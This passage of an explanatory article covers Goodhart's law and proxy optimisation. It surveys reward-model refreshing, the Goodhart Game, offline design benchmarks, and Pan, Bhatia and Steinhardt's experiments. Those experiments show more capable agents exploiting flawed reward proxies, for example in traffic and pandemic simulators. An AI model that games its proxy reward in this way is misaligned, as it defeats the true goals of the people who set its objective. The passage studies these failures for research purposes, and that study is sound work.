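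Armstrong's assumption settles this case. If each unit of y is worth w, G starts at 2 + 10w and ends at 20. For maximising M to be worse than doing nothing, w must exceed 1.8, so an optimiser that controls only x should stop at 10. Reaching that conclusion requires the form of G and the exact budget, which a designer rarely knows.

### Refreshing the proxy

New measurements of G during optimisation can supply the missing knowledge, and they are especially informative because the optimiser tends to select options that the proxy overrates. With proxy A, 1,000 random options will probably include no false bonus, but most winners from best-of-10,000 have one, so measuring G for ten winners would almost certainly reveal the flaw. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) similarly describes repeated human feedback as a sample of the reward model's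 error on the current policy's behaviour.

The main obstacle to retraining the whole reward model in every round is the amount of computation required, which Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) consider too high in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*. Their method, R2M, updates only the reward model's final scoring parts, using information from inside the policy as it changes. It raised the policy's win rate by 5.2% to 8.0% on a benchmark of general instructions and by 6.3% on summarisation, with little extra computation.

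R2M does not collect new human judgements, though. It trains the reward model on the responses that model already scores highest and lowest, as if people had preferred the higher-scoring ones. This can help the reward model keep up with changes in the policy, but it has no obvious way to correct a shared bias towards lists, because if lists score highest, the update treats them as the preferred answers.

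Even fresh human labels fix only the gap between the reward model and the raters. Gao and colleagues note that raters may choose a response that merely appears to be what they want. Collecting more ratings will not reveal mistakes that the raters cannot see. Coste and colleagues leave open how much an ensemble adds once developers regularly collect new labels.

Neth discusses a less demanding policy of stopping when things start getting worse, building a better proxy and starting again. This requires knowing only whether G is rising or falling, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's updating scheme requires knowing how much each attribute currently matters. But the direction of G can also be hard to detect if harm is delayed, or if something unrelated to the optimisation is lowering G.

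Measuring G directly may also be worthwhile. In one of Neth's examples, the best achievable G is 6.6 and fully maximising the proxy yields 4.25. Compared with fully maximising the proxy, it is worth giving up to about 2.4 units of G to find and optimise the true objective.

### Is there a single true objective?

All these methods assume that there is a G to find. But people's preferences can conflict, change with the wording of a question, or be undefined for situations nobody has considered. Several accounts of what a person wants may fit that person's choices equally well. Inverse reward design would treat the disagreement between these accounts as ignorance that more evidence can reduce, but more evidence will not help if no fact settles which account is right.

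Many proxies fail regardless of how this is settled. Teaching pupils the answers to a particular test is a failure under any reasonable account of education, and so is making useless nails under any reasonable account of a factory's purpose. The objection is stronger when a change is an improvement under some plausible accounts of G but not under others. Someone must then decide how to weigh those accounts, and a better estimate of G cannot replace that decision.

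Neth shows that an argument against maximising a proxy can assume very little about G. Suppose the proxy omits some feature that is now above its minimum, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. Optimisation pushes every omitted feature to its minimum, so if it settles on a state with the highest M, that state is worse than the present. In the disk example, G starts at 1.70 and can't exceed 1.41 once y is zero. Replacing G with G², or with any other function that preserves its order, doesn't change the conclusion, because the argument requires only a ranking of states. The ranking can even leave some pairs of states uncompared. The guarantees based on correlation also require a measure of how much better one outcome is than another.

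The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen raises a different worry, that a simplified metric can distort the values it stands for. He calls this value capture. For example, someone who wanted to be healthy may come to care about their step count. Neth agrees that something goes wrong in such cases, but argues that a proxy can be worth using when the full value is too complicated to guide decisions. Neth thinks value capture is often bad because maximising the proxy eventually lowers G, and that a proxy may be harmless if people do not optimise it too hard.

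This reply explains the harm only when G stays fixed. If years of counting steps change what a person wants, they will use their new values to judge whether their life has improved, and may approve of a change they would once have called a loss. Updating the proxy with that answer would make the distortion harder to see. To detect it, a developer needs a record of what people valued before the optimisation began, and must still decide whether a later change of mind was a distortion or the result of learning something.

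## How can methods be tested when the true objective is known?

An experimenter can set aside disputes about what people really want by choosing the true objective, G, in advance and hiding it from the method under test. In experiments on language models, a gold reward model serves as G. The same approach works for other kinds of optimisation.

### The Goodhart Game

*The Goodhart Game* (Maxwell, 2019) proposed a contest in which entrants submit programs. The organisers give each program some inputs labelled with their values under a hidden function G, and the program names the input it predicts has the highest value. Its score is its regret, the highest value of G minus the value of G at the input it named. The labelled inputs represent what an AI system has learned about its operator's wishes.

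Maxwell then adds rules that make the contest more like the situation of a powerful AI system:

- Most inputs have negative values, because most random actions by such a system would be bad for people. The program may abstain for a value of zero, so it has a reason to act only when it is confident.
- Some labels are wrong, or even random. This noise stands for mistakes in the data about what the operator wants.
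- The program must choose from a feasible region that may contain few labelled inputs or none. Without this rule, it could simply name the best labelled input. A real system often can't repeat the best action on record, because that action suited particular circumstances. An input can therefore combine a description of the circumstances, which the organisers fix, with an action, which the program chooses.
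- In one version, the program may ask for the values of a few more inputs, as an AI system might consult its operator. Maxwell doesn't want every test to allow this, because some questions could be harmful for a person to see.

The hidden function can come from people or from a computer. People could rate how much a generated picture looks like a cat, and the program might have to produce a black cat after seeing only tawny ones. Computer-generated functions are cheaper, but the organisers must keep the method of generating them secret, or entrants will tailor their programs to it. Maxwell also wants the functions to be realistic. Many programs would fail on a smooth curve with a single point missing at its peak, but he doubts that such functions are common in the real world.

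He hopes to find out whether a program's chance of naming a negative input is well below 0.1%. It takes about 3,000 rounds without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the chance is even below 0.1%. Organisers could produce that many rounds by changing the feasible region while keeping the same function and data. But a program that has modelled the function wrongly would repeat its mistake across rounds, so 3,000 such rounds are weaker evidence than 3,000 with different functions.

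### One round

Suppose the feasible region contains two candidates, X and Y. The program's model M predicts a value of +5 for X, but X is unlike anything in the data and has a 30% chance of being worth −20. M predicts +2 for Y, which is close to many labelled inputs and is almost certainly worth that much.

| Choice | Value if X is good (70%) | Value if X is bad (30%) | Average value | Average regret |
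|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | −20 | −2.5 | 6.6 |
| Y | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.1 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.1 |

A plain maximiser picks X because 5 is more than 2. A player who maximises expected value picks Y, and would abstain if X were the only candidate. The plain maximiser scores 3 points more in 70% of rounds and 22 points less in the other 30%, so it could easily look like the better player in a short contest.

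The choice depends on how likely X is to be bad. X is better than Y if that probability is below 12%, and better than abstaining if it is below 20%. The hard part of the game is estimating this probability, because the program has almost no data near X.

### How this differs from resisting an attacker

Researchers often compare Goodhart's law to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Maxwell thinks the comparison is weak because an attacker looks for an input that the model gets wrong, whereas an optimiser looks for the input with the highest M, whether or not the model gets it wrong.

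Maxwell also argues that a program shouldn't be expected to resist every attack. Suppose one classifier is right 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time, with unrelated errors. When they disagree, the first is wrong about ten times out of eleven, so an attacker who has the better classifier can easily find inputs that fool the other. Full protection would require perfect accuracy. In the Goodhart Game, an attack is the special case in which someone inspects the program and then restricts it to two inputs, one chosen to deceive it. Maxwell thinks real situations are rarely so adversarial. He suspects that having more options makes Goodhart's law easier to overcome, because the program can choose one supported by good evidence.

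That is true of the player who picks Y, but a plain maximiser with more options has more chances of finding one that M badly overrates.

A commenter, Gurkenglas, objects that the argument about the two classifiers proves too much. A cat detector that accepts close-ups of the sun is worse than a perfect one, but those pictures are far from any likely starting image and so aren't adversarial examples. Maxwell replies that he counts any input deliberately used to fool a classifier as an adversarial example. This broader definition suits Goodhart's law better, since an optimiser can also end up far from where it started.

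Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, points out that training programs to play the game well would take a lot of computation, because each training example is a whole round in which a model must first learn from examples of its own. The work would therefore lag behind the most advanced systems. Steiner still expects useful general lessons, provided that systems don't change qualitatively as they grow. Maxwell answers that the game could also be used to compare existing methods, such as quantilizers and a rival approach.

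### Designing from old measurements

Engineers face a similar problem when testing a new design is expensive or dangerous. In offline model-based optimisation, a method receives a fixed set of past designs with their measured values and must propose better ones without any new tests. Many methods train a model M on the data and search for the design with the highest M. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025), a review of the field, explains that this is difficult because it requires accurate estimates of G for designs outside the data.

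*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a standard test with eight tasks. G comes from a complete table of measurements when the designs are short DNA sequences, a simulator when they are shapes of walking robots, and a trained model when they are superconducting materials. As in Maxwell's game, good designs are rare, and random ones generally score worse than those in the data. A score of 0 matches the worst design in a larger hidden dataset and 1 matches the best, so a new design can score above 1.

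A method can do better than every design in its data by combining their strengths. For example, if G = −x² − y², it could take the ideal x from one past design and the ideal y from another.

The simplest method, gradient ascent, raises M by changing a design in small steps. Trabucco and colleagues ran it for 200 steps, starting from the 128 best designs in each dataset. On DNA sequences of length 8, the best score rose from 0.44 to 0.98. For a four-legged robot called Ant, it fell from 0.57 to 0.29, so optimising M had made good designs worse.

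Design-Bench penalises risky choices less than the Goodhart Game does. Each method submits 128 designs and the main score counts only the best, so a terrible design does no harm if another one is good. In the round above, a player who could submit two candidates like X, with independent risks, and keep the better score would average 2.75 and beat Y. This scoring suits a laboratory that can test 128 molecules and discard the failures, but not a system whose every action has consequences. The paper also gives scores for the median design, which are a better guide for such systems.

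### Teaching the model to be pessimistic

One remedy is to lower M wherever the optimiser is likely to be misled. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train M to minimise

prediction error + α × (average M on tempting designs − average M on the data).

The method finds designs that M scores highly by starting from designs in the data and taking 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current M. Training then lowers M's scores for those designs and raises its scores for the data, so that M doesn't become too low everywhere. If α is too small, M still overrates unfamiliar designs, but if α is too large, the optimiser never moves away from the data. The final search also takes 50 steps, which keeps it within the region where training has made M's scores conservative.

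This is almost the same procedure that attackers use to find adversarial examples, so the two problems are closer in practice than Maxwell suggests. Maximising M leads the optimiser to designs that M overrates, even without any intent to deceive M.

Conservative models averaged 0.985 across seven tasks, compared with 0.852 for the next best method, gradient ascent on the average of several models. All of this lead came from Ant and from a task with 5,126 variables, the settings of a controller for a hopping robot. Plain optimisation went badly wrong on both. On the other five tasks together, conservative models were slightly behind.

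### The best methods of 2025 and 2026

*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares 25 methods on five Design-Bench tasks. The table shows some of the methods, with their average rank across the five tasks and their scores on three of them.

| Method | Average rank | Ant | DNA, length 8 | Superconductor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGTL (2026) | 3.1 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
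| Learning to rank | 4.8 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| ROOT (2025) | 7.1 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| Conservative models | 10.3 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| Gradient ascent | 12.0 | 0.27 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Best design in the data | – | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

UGTL, Qian and colleagues' own method, builds paths that link poor designs in the data to nearby ones with similar or better scores, favouring steps in the direction M predicts will help. It follows that direction less strictly where the predictions of an ensemble of ten models differ. It then trains a generative model on these paths and uses that model to extend them beyond the data. ROOT learns to turn low-scoring designs into high-scoring ones.

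The average ranks don't show how badly a method can fail. Gradient ascent ranks less than two places behind conservative models on average, but it loses half of the starting score on Ant. Many of the differences among the leading methods are no larger than the variation between runs.

Learning to rank trains M to put designs in the right order instead of predicting their exact values. In *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank*, Tan, Xue and colleagues (2024) trained five kinds of model eight times each and tested them on good designs held out of the training data. Low prediction error on those designs was a poor guide to the quality of the final design, with rank correlations of 0.23 for a robot task and −0.24 for DNA. A measure of how well M picked out the top designs had correlations of 0.64 and 0.52. Choosing M by how well it orders the best designs is therefore better than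 choosing it by its average error, though still far from reliable.

*On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) explains part of this. Suppose near-optimal designs are better than the rest by at least γ. The share of pairs that M puts in the wrong order is then at most 4/γ² times the sum of M's mean squared errors on the two groups. If γ is 0.1, the errors must add up to less than 0.0025 before the bound guarantees anything. The paper also shows that when the best designs lie too far from the data, no offline method can avoid being overoptimistic.

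Balkanski and Singer's proofs, which Qian and colleagues review, are even more discouraging. They show that some functions with values between 0 and 1 are easy to minimise if you can query them, and easy to predict accurately on average from samples, but no method can guarantee finding a value much closer than 0.5 to the minimum from any practical number of samples. The samples are enough to predict the value of almost every input, but they lack the details that determine where the minimum is.

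For a function without local traps, Qian and colleagues prove that it is enough for M's gradient to be accurate along the path the optimiser takes, rather than everywhere. If the gradient is wrong by at most ζ along that path and the feasible region has diameter D, a long enough search comes within about ζD of the best value. A designer doesn't know the path in advance, so Qian and colleagues present this result as the motivation for UGTL, not a guarantee for it.

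### When the hidden function is itself a model

For some tasks, nobody can tabulate or simulate G, so researchers train a model to approximate it. In *Overconfident Oracles*, Surana, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) checked how much the results depend on that model. They retrained it with five random seeds and compared 12 methods for designing DNA and proteins. On a task to design a fluorescent protein, three different methods came first, depending on the seed.

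Changing the type of model mattered more. Two methods came first and second under one stand-in for G, but tenth and last under the one from Design-Bench. Surana and colleagues think the main cause is that the stand-ins are unreliable on sequences unlike their training data, which strong optimisers produce. A method can then win by exploiting errors in the stand-in, and the same can happen with gold reward models.

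In *Closed-Form Test Functions for Biophysical Sequence Optimization Algorithms*, Stanton, Alberstein and colleagues (2024) avoid this by defining G with a formula. Each of their Ehrlich functions has several hidden patterns of letters, with fixed gaps between the letters. A sequence's score is the product of the fractions of each pattern it contains. With two patterns of four letters, a sequence with three letters of one and two of the other scores 3/4 × 2/4 = 0.375. Any sequence containing a forbidden pair of neighbouring letters scores minus infinity, which represents a protein that a cell cannot produce.

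The highest possible score is always 1, so regret can be calculated exactly, and a computer can generate as many functions as a test needs. A standard genetic algorithm solved easy functions quickly but failed on harder ones after more than 500 million evaluations. These functions meet several of Maxwell's requirements, though Stanton and colleagues let the algorithm query G freely. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) also uses them to test optimisation under constraints.

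### What happens as agents become more capable?

The tests above mostly hold the optimiser's ability fixed. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) instead kept each proxy fixed and made the agent more capable. They wrote nine flawed reward functions for four environments and trained agents whose neural networks differed in size by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

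| Environment | Proxies | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Pandemic policy | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin dosing | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Four proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, and one of these led to a fall in G. Another four replaced or left out a consideration, for example by using average speed instead of commuting time, and three of these led to a fall. The last proxy measured speed only near a junction and also led to a fall.

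The sudden drops came with changes in behaviour. In the traffic simulator, where M was average speed, the larger networks kept a car on the slip road, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment, while smaller networks slowed the other cars slightly to let it merge. In the pandemic simulator, where M ignored political costs, larger networks imposed restrictions before the public could see signs of infection. This kept both infections and average restrictions low but was politically unpopular.

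In Riverraid, G was the game score, and one proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, so G rose with M.

Pan and colleagues also varied other abilities. G tended to fall when traffic agents could control their acceleration more precisely and when pandemic agents had more test results. In Riverraid, longer training eventually lowered G with a proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement, although the paper doesn't count that proxy among the five failures. So whether a proxy looks safe can depend on which ability the experimenter increases.

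In most cases M and G had a clear positive correlation, even among runs of agents that exploited the proxy. Results from smaller agents would also have given little warning of the sudden drops. This is a problem for Steiner's hope that lessons from small systems will carry over to large ones. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with a trusted agent's, but every detector they tried did poorly on at least one task.

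### The experimenter chooses the answer

In the insulin experiment, the choice of G determines whether an agent that spends more to protect the patient counts as a success or a failure. Pan and colleagues set M to the patient's health risk and G to the expected cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk but used so much insulin that treatment became more expensive, so they did worse on G. Laidlaw and colleagues made almost the opposite choice, with health risk as G and extra weight on cost in M, so the same behaviour would count as a success.

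The researchers wrote all nine proxies to be flawed, so five failures out of nine is not an estimate of how often proxies fail. The experiments do show that greater ability can turn a harmless proxy into a harmful one, and that the change can be abrupt.

Comparisons between methods are more trustworthy, because every method faces the same G and the same data. But a ranking applies only to functions like those in the test, and designers gradually learn what works on a public benchmark. *End-to-End Differentiable Diffusion Conditioning for Physics-Informed Optimization* (2026) was still using Design-Bench tasks in October 2026. Maxwell's rule about secrecy was meant to prevent designers from adapting to a test in this way, and new tasks also help. *Towards Universal Offline Black-Box Optimization via Learning Language Model Embeddings* (2025) uses a newer benchmark, SOO-Bench, which includes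 problems such as planning a spacecraft's route to Saturn and also measures how stable a method's results are.

The hidden function in these tests also stays the same whatever the optimiser does, so success at designing DNA is no evidence that a method works when borrowers learn to inflate their scores or when people's values change as they pursue a metric.

Anyone with real measurements can run a small test on their own G by hiding the best tenth of their designs, training M on the rest and checking whether M ranks the hidden designs near the top. This tests M only as far as the best design already measured, and an optimiser will usually go further.
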